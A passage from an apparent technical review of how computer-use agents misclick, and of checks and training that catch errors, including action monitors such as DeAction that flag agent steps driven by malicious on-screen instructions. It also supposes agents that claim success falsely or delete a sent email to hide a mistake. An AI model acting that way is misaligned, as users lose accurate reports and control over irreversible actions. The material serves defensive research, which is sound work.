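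Simple zoom achieved most of the gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are small. AdaGround added 2.7 percentage points but took more than three times as long. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, neither method helped. Wang, Jing and colleagues tuned AdaGround on three test sets, including these two, but it also raised accuracy on UI-Vision, which they didn't use for tuning, from 23.7% to 32.0%.

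The extra time gives the screen longer to change. If relevant changes occur at random about once every ten minutes, the chance of one during the click calculation on ScreenSpot-Pro rises from 0.8% with one look to 4.1% with AdaGround. That increase is smaller than the 14.9-point gain in accuracy. If changes occur once a minute, the chance rises from 7.5% to 34%, an increase that outweighs the accuracy gain unless the harness checks the screen again before clicking.

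Zooming can also cut out information that the model needs, which is how ZoomClick lowered the ConClick model's accuracy on OSWorld-G. A spreadsheet cell, for example, looks like its neighbours, and its row and column labels may lie outside the enlarged view. Qwen3-VL-8B identified 20 instructions as requests for a cell. It found the correct cell for 15 of them in a single pass, but for only 13 after zooming. AdaGround brought the number back to 15 by locating the row and column labels separately.

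### When the right element isn't there

Sometimes an agent should not click at all. For example, if someone has already paid an invoice, the page may no longer have a "Pay now" button, and an agent looking for one could click something else.

OSWorld-G includes 54 instructions whose target isn't on the screen. In a single pass, Qwen3-VL-8B declined none of them. AdaGround asks the model whether any element on the screen fits the instruction, then averages the probability of "Yes" with the probability from the red-circle check. If the average is below 3%, it doesn't click.

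With this rule, the model declined 15 of the 54 impossible instructions and wrongly declined four of the 510 possible ones. When it relied only on the question about the whole screen, it declined 24 impossible instructions but also 31 possible ones. Wang, Jing and colleagues chose the first rule to avoid needless refusals, so the model still clicked something for the other 39 impossible instructions, where any click was wrong.

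### A guarantee for the average click

SafeGround limits the error rate across all accepted clicks, but most clicks do little harm if they miss. The limit can hold even if the agent is very unreliable on the few clicks that matter. Suppose it accepts 1,000 clicks under a 5% limit:

| Type of click | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 39 | 4.0% |
| Consequential | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
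| All | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

The agent meets the limit even though half of its consequential clicks are wrong. A developer could set a separate threshold for consequential clicks, but would need many more examples of them. Showing with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1% would take about 300 accepted clicks without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the developer sorted clicks by what the agent meant to click, accidental payments would also be counted as ordinary clicks.

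The guarantee also assumes that future screens resemble the test cases. A redesigned website or a change in how a commercial model handles images can break this assumption. Kumar and colleagues saw a small failure of this kind with Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, where circles meant to contain the target's centre 95% of the time did so only 92.6% of the time.

### Confident and wrong

A model that chooses the same wrong button every time looks certain. If the correct button is "Review details" but all ten of SafeGround's samples hit "Pay now", the uncertainty score is 0.02, the same as if all ten had hit the correct button. PACE has the same weakness, because the model may be confident in every digit of the wrong coordinates.

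Li and colleagues found this problem in the 5% of clicks with the highest PACE confidence for each of five models. EvoCUA-8B got 97.7% of these clicks right, but UI-TARS-7B-DPO got only 40.5%, and the average was 73.2%. In the SafeGround study, confident errors help explain why GTA1-7B couldn't meet any tested limit below 46%.

More randomness in a model's answers can reveal some hidden uncertainty. When Wang, Fan and Wang raised the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0, the AUROC of SafeGround's score for Holo1.5-3B rose from 0.68 to 0.81. But if the model confidently mistakes one element for another, repeating the question won't help much.

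Asking the same model to check its answer has a similar limit. On ScreenSpot-Pro, AdaGround had to choose between a right position and a wrong one in 227 cases. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in 78% of them, so seeing its click marked on the screen does help somewhat. But AdaGround uses the same check to choose a position, decide whether to look again and decide whether to decline, so a preference for a plausible wrong element can affect every later step.

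A second, different model may not make the same mistake, but models often click the same distractors. The second model also receives a click only when the first appears uncertain, so confident errors never reach it.

### Setting the threshold by cost

SafeGround leaves the error limit to the user, but a simple comparison of costs can guide the choice. Let p be the chance that a click is wrong, C the cost of a wrong click and A the cost of asking the user. If the user would catch every error, the agent should ask when:

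p > A ÷ C

Suppose each question costs the user $0.25 in time and attention. The thresholds for four possible errors are:

| Result of a wrong click | Assumed cost | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a help page | $0.10 | Never ask |
| Clears a short form | $2.50 | 10% |
| Sends an unfinished email | $25 | 1% |
| Sends an unrecoverable payment | $1,250 | 0.02% |

Demonstrating an error rate below 0.02% would take about 15,000 accepted clicks without a mistake. Current confidence estimates are far less reliable than that, so an agent should always ask before such a payment, as OpenAI's agents did in nearly all tests of financial transactions. Confidence estimates are more useful for moderately serious errors, where asking every time would be a nuisance.

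If users catch only a share c of the errors, the threshold becomes A ÷ (c × C). At c = 50%, the threshold doubles, because asking is less useful when users often approve without reading.

If EvoCUA-8B asked the user about 10% of its clicks, the user would have to answer three questions in a 30-click task, or 30 a day when running ten such tasks. Its ScreenSpot-v2 results suggest that this would prevent little more than a third of the wrong clicks. An agent could ask less often by zooming in first and asking only if its confidence is still low, since a few seconds of computing usually bother the user less than an interruption.

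The cost of a wrong click also depends on what the agent might hit instead. Suppose seven of ten sampled clicks land on "Review details" and three on "Pay now". If an unwanted payment costs $1,250, the expected cost of clicking is 0.3 × $1,250 = $375, so the agent should ask. If the three stray clicks land on "Help" instead, where a misclick costs $0.10, the expected cost is 0.3 × $0.10 = $0.03, so the agent should click. SafeGround gives both cases the same score because it measures how spread out the clicks are, not what they would do. Software that looked up the element under each sampled click could distinguish the two cases, and it could warn of a possible payment even when the agent doesn't intend to make one.

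## Checking a click before it is sent

The same lookup can check the click an agent is about to make. An agent that works from pixels chooses a pair of coordinates without learning which element is there. The browser or operating system has that information because it determines which element receives the click, so a harness can query it before sending the click.

### Looking up the element

Suppose "Review details" runs from 600 to 720 pixels across the invoice page and "Pay now" from 744 to 864. The model states its intent as "Click the Review details button" and returns the coordinates (760, 410). The check has four steps:

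1. **Convert:** The harness converts the coordinates to the real screen first, so the check also covers scaling faults.
2. **Look up:** It asks the browser which element would receive a click at (760, 410). The answer is an element with the role "button" and the name "Pay now".
3. **Compare:** It compares this with the stated target, a button called "Review details". The roles match, but the names don't.
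4. **Stop or correct:** It cancels the click and tells the model what it would have hit. Alternatively, it finds the button called "Review details" and clicks its centre at (660, 410).

Correcting the click saves another call to the model, but it is safe only if exactly one element on the page matches the stated target. If none or several match, the harness should stop.

Comparing the model's description of its target with the element under the click can be difficult. A model may write "open the invoice's details" instead of quoting the label, and an exact text match would then block a correct click. A looser comparison might accept a neighbouring button called "Review and pay". Developers can avoid much of this problem by having the model copy the label exactly. Elements are also nested, so the browser may return the text inside a button, and the harness then has to find the enclosing button.

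A strict check would also block some of the harmless misses that Yuan and colleagues found, such as a click on a product's picture instead of its title.

The check guards against misclicks but not misreadings. If the agent misreads the amount and means to press "Pay now", the names match and the payment goes through.

### What Chrome checks

Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes code for an agent that operates web pages. Before the agent clicks at a set of coordinates, the code looks up the element there, starting with any open pop-up, and compares it with the element at the same point when the browser last recorded the page. This detects a changed screen, but the code does not compare the element with the agent's stated target. If the coordinates mistakenly fell on "Pay now" from the start, the two elements match and the click goes ahead.

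A mismatch stops the click only when a particular setting is on. Otherwise, the browser logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. It also allows the click if it has no earlier record of the page or if the record doesn't identify the element. Comments in the code mark both cases as unresolved.

Chromium sorts the results of these checks into seven categories, including "wrong node at coordinate". Google could use the counts to estimate how often real pages change between the screenshot and the click, which the staged tests of outdated screenshots couldn't show.

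When the agent names an element instead of giving coordinates, Chromium can correct the position of the click. It first tests the centre of the element's visible area. If something else would receive the click, Chromium excludes the area covered by that obstacle and tries the centre of what remains. For example, if a cookie banner covers the left 80 pixels of "Review details", including its centre at x = 660, Chromium tries x = 700, the middle of the uncovered part. If it finds no clear point within its limit, it returns to the original centre, and a separate check can refuse the click because the element is covered. Chromium also refuses to click disabled form controls.

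Playwright applies similar rules. A newsletter from TinyFish, a web automation company, lists five: exactly one element matches the description, it is visible, it has stopped moving, it is enabled, and nothing on top of it would receive the click. These rules make sure the click reaches the element the agent named, but they can't detect whether the agent named the wrong one.

### Where the lookup fails

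Some screens give the harness little to compare, and others give a misleading answer.

| Situation | What the lookup returns | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Icon without a label | A button with no name | The harness has nothing to compare with the stated target |
| Drawn canvas | One element for the whole drawing | Every click inside the canvas looks the same |
| Remote desktop | The window that displays the other computer | The buttons on the other computer are missing |
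| Embedded frame | The frame, but not the button inside it | The harness can't tell "Pay" from "Cancel" |
| Invisible layer | The layer on top of the button | The harness stops a click that looks correct in the screenshot |
| Duplicate names | A button with the right name | The harness may approve a click on the wrong invoice |

Duplicate names are particularly dangerous because a wrong click can still pass the check. If a page lists ten invoices with a "Pay now" button beside each, a click that lands one row too low still hits a button with the expected role and name. To catch the error, the harness would also have to compare the supplier or invoice number in that row with the intended one.

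Embedded frames matter because many shops use them to place a payment company's form inside their own page. A script in the outer page normally can't inspect a frame from another website, but the browser can. Chromium works out which frame a click would reach and cancels the click if the last record of the page shows a different frame there. Its developers note that the lookup still mishandles some shapes, such as elements clipped to an irregular outline.

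When an invisible layer covers a button, the browser correctly reports that the layer will receive the click, but the harness can't easily determine what the layer does. Stopping is right if the layer opens an advertisement, but it needlessly interrupts the task if the layer passes the click on to "Review details". On a desktop, the accessibility tree may instead report the button underneath, so the check passes even though the layer will intercept the click.

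### Agents that use both pixels and structure

An agent can also use the page's structure when it chooses the click, which leaves fewer errors for a later check to catch. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that plans mainly from the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot only for what the tree leaves out, such as charts and games.

*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop software, gives its agent the accessibility tree and a screenshot with a numbered label on each element. The agent chooses an element by number, but it can pick a neighbouring element's number by mistake. The benchmark instructs it to double-check labels that are close together. Labels can also hide the icons they mark, so the agent receives the unmarked screenshot as well. If an element has no number, the agent uses coordinates instead. The structural check is also likely to be weak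 for such elements, since the check and the numbering both rely on the software's description of its elements.

*AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that judge other agents' work, limits coordinates in another way. Its prompt tells the agent not to guess generic positions, such as the middle of the screen, unless they fall inside an element in the current tree, and warns that the tree may be cut short. The same caution applies when a harness searches for "Review details", because one match in a shortened list doesn't prove that the page has only one such button.

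Two studies measured how these inputs affect task completion. *ProjGuard* (2026), a study of safety monitoring, compared three kinds of input on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar website, with about 105 runs for each kind of input.

| Model | Screenshot only | Tree only | Tree and screenshot | Numbered labels |
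|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0% | Not tested | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | Not tested | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested | 12.5% | 8.6% | Not tested |

Adding the tree helped Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.2, and both models scored lowest with numbered labels. Gemini did slightly worse with screenshots, but that could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 4.

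The model's ability may explain some of this variation. *Read More, Think More* (2026), a study of web agents, found that more capable models benefited more from adding screenshots to the tree. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, found that agents generally did better with the tree than with screenshots alone, but notes that the tree is often unavailable in real deployments.

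All of these results measure completed tasks, not misclicks, so the gain of 6.5 percentage points for Opus 4.5 could come from better clicking, reading or planning.

### A guardrail that examines the button and the reasoning

A guardrail can still examine the pixels around the click when the page's structure is unavailable. Liu and colleagues, who defined the visual confused deputy, built one that runs two separate checks before each click.

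The image check crops a 100 × 100 pixel square around the click and compares it with stored pictures of restricted and permitted buttons. The restricted ones include red buttons with labels such as "Delete All". The text check compares the agent's written reasoning with short descriptions of dangerous actions, such as resetting everyone's passwords, and safe ones, such as saving a document. Each check takes its result from the most similar stored example. In the basic version, the guardrail blocks the click if either check finds a risk. Together, the checks take about 0.014 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

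Liu and colleagues tested the guardrail on 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. They simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each, for 1,040 test cases. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall) and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones (its specificity). With the image check alone, recall was 83.1% and specificity was the same.

Liu and colleagues report that the text check flagged 24.2% of correct clicks as wrong, so it is unclear how it could catch more misclicks without raising more false alarms. The combined version presumably gives it less weight.

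Three-quarters of the test clicks were wrong, a far higher error rate than an agent would normally have. The table applies the same recall and specificity to 1,000 clicks with the 2% misclick rate assumed earlier.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misclicks | 17 | 3 |
| 980 correct clicks | 110 | 870 |

The guardrail would stop more than six correct clicks for every misclick it caught. It would raise about three false alarms in a 30-click task. A harness could send blocked clicks back to the agent for another attempt instead of interrupting the user, but each attempt takes time.

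Real misclicks may also be harder to detect than simulated ones. The test apparently placed its wrong clicks at random, whereas models that misclick tend to click elements that resemble the target. The image check was least accurate, at 75%, in PowerPoint, Blender and Premiere, which have many small, similar icons.

In another test, Liu and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and allowed four of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven was a true grounding error, an agent's click on "Install Now" when it meant to press "Cancel". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail caught the other six because the buttons looked dangerous. In some of these, the user had asked for the action. In others, the harm depended on which file the agent had selected or attached, and the guardrail can't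 check that.

Storing more examples may also lead the guardrail to block more safe actions. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of text descriptions, it allowed three of the six safe actions instead of four.

### An accidental click on a plain "Send" button

Suppose an agent has written an email and wants the user to read it before it goes out. The agent tries to click "Save draft", but its coordinates fall on a plain grey "Send" button. The image check approves the click because a grey button doesn't look dangerous, and the text check approves it because saving a draft is harmless, so the email is sent.

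In ten of Liu and colleagues' 20 scenarios, the button was plain but the agent's reasoning was openly dangerous, such as sending stolen passwords for software to an outside server. The text check caught all ten and the image check caught none. None of the 20 scenarios combined harmless reasoning with an accidental click.

The weakness comes from checking the button and the reasoning separately. Neither looks dangerous, and the mismatch between them is the only sign of an error. The structural check would catch this case because "Send" doesn't match "Save draft". Where the structure is unavailable, text-recognition software could read the label from the image around the click and compare it with the stated target.

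Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that a small model could make such a comparison. They gave their model 200 examples of reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it matched 96.5% of them to the right instruction. But button labels are much shorter than instructions, which may make them harder to match. In a related test, the model wrongly rejected 8% of correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to short, generic instructions.

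### Reviewing each action against the user's request

A click can also match the agent's stated target and still be wrong. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each action with what the user asked for. They call an action misaligned if it follows someone else's instructions, has consequences the user didn't authorize or want, or has no reasonable connection to the task. An accidental click on "Pay now" would therefore be misaligned. An unsuccessful attempt still counts as aligned if it was a genuine step towards the goal, so an accidental click on empty space would be aligned.

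The MisActBench test set has 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Three people labelled each action, with high agreement. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed malicious instructions on the screen. The other 438 arose without an attacker.

Almost none of those 438 are likely to be misclicks. Natural errors were too rare to collect in large numbers, so Ning and colleagues inserted unwanted goals into successful runs. In one example, the user wanted the subtitles extracted from a video. A language model chose "delete the original video" as a plausible extra goal, and the researchers inserted the command to do so. They also removed clicks on empty areas before labelling. MisActBench therefore mostly tests whether a detector can recognize bad decisions.

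The detector, DeAction, receives the user's request, a written summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It doesn't need the agent's reasoning. A language model first checks whether the action is an obvious step in the task. If it isn't, the model examines the screen for malicious instructions, describes what the action does, predicts the result and compares that with the request. When DeAction flags an action, it gives the reason, and the agent can revise its choice up to three times.

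With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its objections were correct. It did less well without an attacker:

| Type of misaligned action | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Follows malicious instructions | 89.9% |
| Causes harm without an attacker | 73.8% |
| Irrelevant to the task but harmless | 67.7% |

The last two rows combined give a detection rate of about 71% for errors that involved no attacker. It is unclear which model produced these figures, because they imply an overall rate of 81.4%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the four models Ning and colleagues tested.

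On ordinary OSWorld tasks, DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps. The share of tasks completed changed little for two of the three agents, falling from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rising from 39.0% to 39.6% for OpenCUA-72B. OpenAI's agent improved from 26.0% to 30.7%. Ning and colleagues took the scores without DeAction from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning the agents, so small differences may mean little.

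DeAction can also make the same kind of error as the agent it reviews. In one case, a user wanted a summary slide in LibreOffice Impress, and the agent clicked the "Slide" menu at (339, 76). DeAction wrongly predicted that this would open the "Window" menu and flagged the click. The reverse error would be more dangerous, because DeAction would approve a payment if it mistook a click on "Pay now" for a click on "Review details".

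The review is also slow, taking about 7 seconds per step on average. Xu measured roughly the same delay between a screenshot and the resulting click, so adding the review gives the screen about twice as long to change.

### What each check knows that the agent doesn't

The three checks differ most in the evidence they add.

| Check | Evidence the agent lacks | Accidental click on "Pay now" | Deliberate payment the user didn't want |
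|---|---|---|---|
| Structural lookup | The role and name of the element that will receive the click | Stops it if the stated target has a different name | Misses it, because the button matches the plan |
| Liu and colleagues' guardrail | A close view of the click's position, and stored examples of risky buttons and reasoning | Stops it if the button looks dangerous | Stops it if the button or the reasoning looks dangerous |
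| DeAction | None about the screen, only a second judgment of the same screenshot | Stops it if it locates the click correctly | Stops it if it understands the request better than the agent did |

The structural lookup adds the most for an agent that works only from pixels, because the answer comes from the software that will handle the click. It adds less for an agent that already chooses elements by reference. Liu and colleagues' image check also uses pixels, but it still adds information, since a model that outputs coordinates isn't normally given a close-up of where they fall. The guardrail has to take its own screenshot, because a reused one may be outdated or altered.

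DeAction is useful when the agent reads the screen correctly but chooses a bad action, an error the lookup can't detect. It is less reliable for misclicks because the agent and the reviewer both have to infer from an image what is at a pair of coordinates.

A harness could combine the two checks by looking up the element first and giving the reviewer "button 'Pay now'" instead of (760, 410). The reviewer would then only have to decide whether the user wanted to pay, without guessing which button the click would hit. The harness could save time by requesting the slow review only when the element's name suggests a consequential action, such as "Pay", "Send" or "Delete". For a button labelled "OK", the harness would need more context, because the name doesn't show what the user is agreeing to.

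## Training agents to check the screen after each action

Checks before a click can't prevent every error, but the next screenshot often shows what the click did. An agent that clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details" will probably see a receipt where it expected a list of charges. It can limit the damage only if it notices the difference and reacts sensibly.

The whole behaviour has four steps:

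1. **State the expected result:** The agent writes, for example, "The invoice details open and the invoice is still unpaid."
2. **Act:** It clicks.
3. **Compare:** It checks the new screenshot against what it wrote.
4. **Decide:** It continues if the two match. If they don't, it undoes the step where that is possible, or stops and tells the user.

The expected result has to be specific. "A new page opens" is true whether the receipt or the invoice details open, and "The email is sent" is true even if it went to the wrong person.

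*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects this behaviour to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control. If a system doesn't use the results of its actions to correct itself, its errors accumulate. Agents receive a new screenshot after an action, but a language model may repeat its old plan without taking the result into account, which the paper calls "feedback blindness".

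### Prompting for a check

The simplest remedy is to ask for a check in the prompt. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) describes an early method, Reflexion, in which an agent puts feedback such as an error message into words and uses it in later attempts. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) checks in a separate step whether each action succeeded before moving on. *CUADebug* (2026) prompts a model to compare the screenshots before and after suspicious steps, but only to diagnose a finished run.

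Developers can add such a prompt to almost any model, but the check then relies on the model's existing ability. Training a model to operate software can weaken that ability, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *GUI-Reflection*. They showed models two consecutive screenshots and a stated purpose, and asked whether the action between them had achieved that purpose. In a second test, they asked which action would undo a given step. The table shows the effect of two kinds of training on one model, InternVL2.5-8B.

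| Version of the model | Failed actions recognized | Successful actions recognized | Correct undo action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on interfaces | 51.1% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| After ordinary training on interfaces | 21.6% | 94.4% | 40.7% |
| After training that included these two tasks | 93.5% | 81.6% | 93.8% |

After ordinary training, the model judged 78% of the failed actions successful. Adding examples of the two tasks to the training reversed this loss of accuracy, but the model then rejected 18% of successful actions. The "failed" cases were real actions paired with the wrong purpose, and these mismatches may be easier to recognize than an agent's own errors.

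### Demonstrations of mistakes and recoveries

Ordinary training data consists mostly of runs without mistakes, so a model rarely sees what to do after one. Wu, Ma and colleagues created the missing examples from successful runs on phones. In one method, a language model rewrites the task so that a correct step becomes a natural mistake, then writes a suitable reaction. In the other, they insert a click that does nothing and edit the next step to include a comment on the failure.

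The agent then practised on simulated phones. Whenever it failed a task, software found its first wrong step and supplied both the correct action and a good response to the wrong one. On the harder tasks, an agent trained without the demonstrations or corrections succeeded 14.6% of the time. Adding the demonstrations raised that to 23.6%, and adding the corrections during practice raised it to 34.7%. Wu, Ma and colleagues say an earlier agent, UI-TARS, also learned from its errors in live practice but depended on people to annotate them.

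In one example, an agent had to switch on some alarms but hit an alarm's time instead of its switch, which opened the settings. It detected the error and pressed "Cancel" to return to the list.

The training data is based on the assumption that the phone's "Back" button restores the previous screen. That is usually true of navigation. After an accidental payment, "Back" may return the agent to the invoice page, but it does not reverse the payment.

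Constructed mistakes may also differ from the ones agents make. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected real mistakes by having three agents attempt 20,000 tasks many times. Its method, RoTS, returns to fragile points in successful runs to discover new errors. In failed runs, it returns to the point of error and lets an agent try to recover with advice drawn from other attempts.

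A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations with no reflection on errors completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks. Replacing a tenth of the training set with examples of people reflecting on their own errors raised this to 16.1%, while using examples of reflection on agents' errors instead raised it to 18.8%. Human errors may therefore be a poor substitute for an agent's own in this kind of training.

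Training on more examples of reflection can make results worse. When all the training data came from RoTS, the best result was 21.4%, with reflection in 10% of the examples. When reflection was in 30% of the examples, the result fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection at all.

Bu and colleagues also built GUI-RobustEval, a 1,216-case test of recovery. It replays a run past a known error, then hands control to the agent being tested. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognized the error immediately in 65.4% of cases, the team's own RoTS-32B in 58.8% and GPT-5.1 in 33.9%. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error, but 33.5% when it took over after five. Early detection therefore helps, but some errors don't become visible until several steps later, when checking the screen against the last expected result may not reveal them.

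An agent that notices a misclick still has to click accurately to repair it. GPT-5.1 recognized errors about equally often with and without Jedi-7B, a separate model that locates click targets. But one step after an error, it completed 44.2% of tasks with Jedi-7B and 16.5% without it.

### Rewards for reporting a failed step

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses both demonstrations and rewards to train an agent called VeriGUI. At each step, VeriGUI judges whether its last action had the expected effect, chooses the next action and states what effect that action should have. Demonstrations show a model how to react well, while rewards can penalize it for claiming a success that didn't happen.

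The first stage of training includes failures made by showing the model an unchanged screen together with a record that an action has taken place. In the second stage, the model earns 1 point for a correct verdict on the last action. It loses 2 points for calling a failed action successful and 0.5 for calling a successful action failed. Suppose the model believes the action worked with probability p. The expected scores are:

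claiming success: p − 2 × (1 − p) = 3p − 2

reporting failure: (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 1 − 1.5p

Claiming success earns the agent a higher reward on average only when the probability that the action succeeded is above two thirds, so the reward favours reporting failure in doubtful cases. The agent is rewarded separately for choosing the action and for describing its effect.

The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter model responded to staged failures at each stage of training. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the model could also try a different action that was wrong.

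| Training | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Successful examples only | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed examples | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| Both, followed by rewards | 24.3% | 51.1% |

As in the *GUI-Reflection* test, training on successes alone made the model worse at handling failure.

These staged failures all leave the screen unchanged. Zhang, Xue and colleagues justify this choice with evidence that repeated, ineffective actions caused 72.3% of failures in 1,265 earlier runs. But that figure covers only why tasks failed, so it could miss errors such as an accidental payment, which may not prevent an agent from finishing its task. Most wrong clicks in the *CONCLICK* study hit another element, and many of those would change the screen. Zhang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves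 out unintended navigation. In live apps, where failures were more varied, VeriGUI outperformed the models it was built from, though its ordinary training probably explains part of that gain.

OpenAI discloses much less about its methods. Its safety report on Operator doesn't describe the rewards that taught the model to correct errors, or how often the corrections succeed. It does describe how mistakes often compounded when Operator edited code on screen, and how Operator used up its remaining time in failed attempts to fix them.

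### Judging each step and going back

A developer can also have a separate model judge each action's result. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) divides the work among four parts. A generator chooses an action. A rule-based verifier checks that the action is valid and has changed the page, and a judger compares the pages before and after to decide whether the action helped. If either check fails, a reflector proposes a replacement action and the cycle repeats.

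The judger learned from about 260,000 correct actions and 27,000 of the generator's errors. The reflector's training included some correct actions, so that it would learn to leave them unchanged. The judger's verdicts also served as rewards to train the generator and reflector further. On Mobile3M, a set of recorded phone apps, checking and going back raised the share of completed tasks from 48.5% to 54.1%.

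The improvement in individual actions was small. The next table converts the reported results to 1,000 actions.

| Actions | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 195 wrong | 85, of which the reflector repaired 24 | 110 |
| 805 correct | 28, of which the reflector made 8 wrong | 777 |

The system repaired about 12% of the wrong actions, and the total number of errors fell from 195 to 179.

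Whether the system repairs more errors than it creates depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose only 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, as in the earlier estimate of harm from misclicks, and the system repairs and spoils actions at the same rates. In 1,000 actions, it would repair about two errors and create about nine. It would repair more than it created only if the agent's error rate were above about 7%.

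This may help explain why a judge, or critic, can make a capable agent worse. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested several critics on web, phone and desktop tasks. One of them, GUI-Critic-R1, was trained for phone interfaces. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average success rate from 31.0% to 32.4% but lowered the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's from 41.4% to 36.1%.

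The paper's own critic, HIVIG, raised the two agents' scores to 38.3% and 50.4%. After each action, HIVIG compares the old and new screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved. It also reviews the next action before the agent carries it out.

HIVIG's training included 32,000 examples of correct and deliberately altered actions, with a red cross marking the position of each click. In 30% of the examples, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention, so the critic had to examine what was under the cross. Realistic errors for this kind of training are scarce. *OS-Oracle* (2025) creates them by simulating common failures, including operations that fail without the agent detecting the failure.

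BacktrackAgent's judger and reflector also helped much more when they could see what an action did. When they saw only a mark showing where the click would land, the gain in completed tasks fell from 5.65 percentage points to 0.7. On Mobile3M, the agent could return to an earlier page without side effects because the dataset records where each action leads. On a live website, it would have to click "Pay now" to see the result, which could submit a real payment.

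### Task success and remaining harm

*GUI-Reflection*, *BacktrackAgent*, *Don't Act Blindly* and *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* report measures such as completed tasks, correct steps and recoveries. None of these measures counts unwanted payments, messages or deletions, which can still happen when agents complete more tasks. For example, Wu, Gao and colleagues count a task as successful if the agent reaches the right final page. An agent asked to open an invoice's details could pay the invoice by accident, go back, open the details and still be counted as successful.

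Operator's errors give a rough idea of what checking afterwards could achieve. OpenAI judged eight of the 13 errors easy to reverse. Suppose a check catches and repairs a share q of those eight and none of the other five. Then:

share of errors remaining = (13 − 8 × q) ÷ 13

| Reversible errors caught and repaired (q) | Errors remaining | Share of the original 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, BacktrackAgent's repair rate | 12.0 | 93% |
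| 50% | 9.0 | 69% |
| 90% | 5.8 | 45% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 38% |

Even at 90%, about 45% of the errors remain, and most of those are serious. If a serious error does ten times as much harm as a reversible one, total harm falls by only 12%, from 58 units to 50.8.

The assumption about the other five errors is somewhat too strict. An agent that immediately noticed the wrong date on the medication reminder could correct it, and it might also be able to cancel the food order. If checking the screen also let the agent repair those two errors 90% of the time, about 31% of the 13 errors would remain.

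A 90% repair rate may be too high, however. OpenAI's count used a model that had presumably already learned to correct its mistakes, so the 13 errors may be the ones it failed to notice or repair, and a better check would have to catch those.

Detecting an error can still help when the agent can't undo it. A user who learns immediately that an email went to the wrong person can warn the recipient or change a password that the email contained. For the user to learn this, the agent has to stop and report the error, whereas the correct response in VeriGUI's failure examples is a new action. Training that rewards an agent only for finishing the task gives it little reason to stop.

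### How checking can cause new errors

An action can succeed even if the next screenshot looks unchanged. Suppose the agent clicks "Pay now" and the payment service takes eight seconds to respond. The next screenshot still shows the invoice, so the agent concludes that the click missed and clicks again, which may pay the invoice twice. Training on VeriGUI's staged failures could encourage this mistake, because in those examples an unchanged screen always means that the action failed, and the right response is typically a corrected version of the action. For consequential actions, an agent should wait and look for a record of the first attempt before trying again.

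Retrying a missed click can also hit the wrong element. In another of Wu, Ma and colleagues' tests, the model found out that its click was wrong and tried again. After the special training, its accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 85.1% to 89.6% with two more attempts, so it corrected about 30% of its misses and was still wrong on the rest after three clicks. The extra clicks do nothing on a saved screenshot, but each one could press another button on a live page.

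An agent can do further harm when it tries to undo a mistake. If it has emailed the wrong person, it might delete the message from the "Sent" folder, which leaves the recipient's copy in place and makes the error harder for the user to find. If it tries to reverse an accidental payment, it might cancel a different, legitimate one. The safest rule is probably to let an agent undo simple navigation by itself but require the user's approval before it sends, deletes or pays for anything as part of a repair.

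The added delay is a smaller problem. VeriGUI's 7-billion-parameter version took 2.40 seconds per step, compared with 1.29 for the model it was built from. Whole tasks took only about 29% longer, partly because the agent wasted less effort on failed actions. If relevant changes to the screen occur about once every ten minutes, the extra 1.1 seconds raise the chance that one occurs before the next click by about 0.2 percentage points. BacktrackAgent roughly doubled the time per step. Bu and colleagues also found that their trained agent sometimes wasted steps on reflection.

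Checking also works poorly after a misreading. An agent that misreads an amount will expect a receipt for the wrong amount, and it may misread the receipt in the same way. A separate judge may share the error if it relies on the agent's description of its actions.

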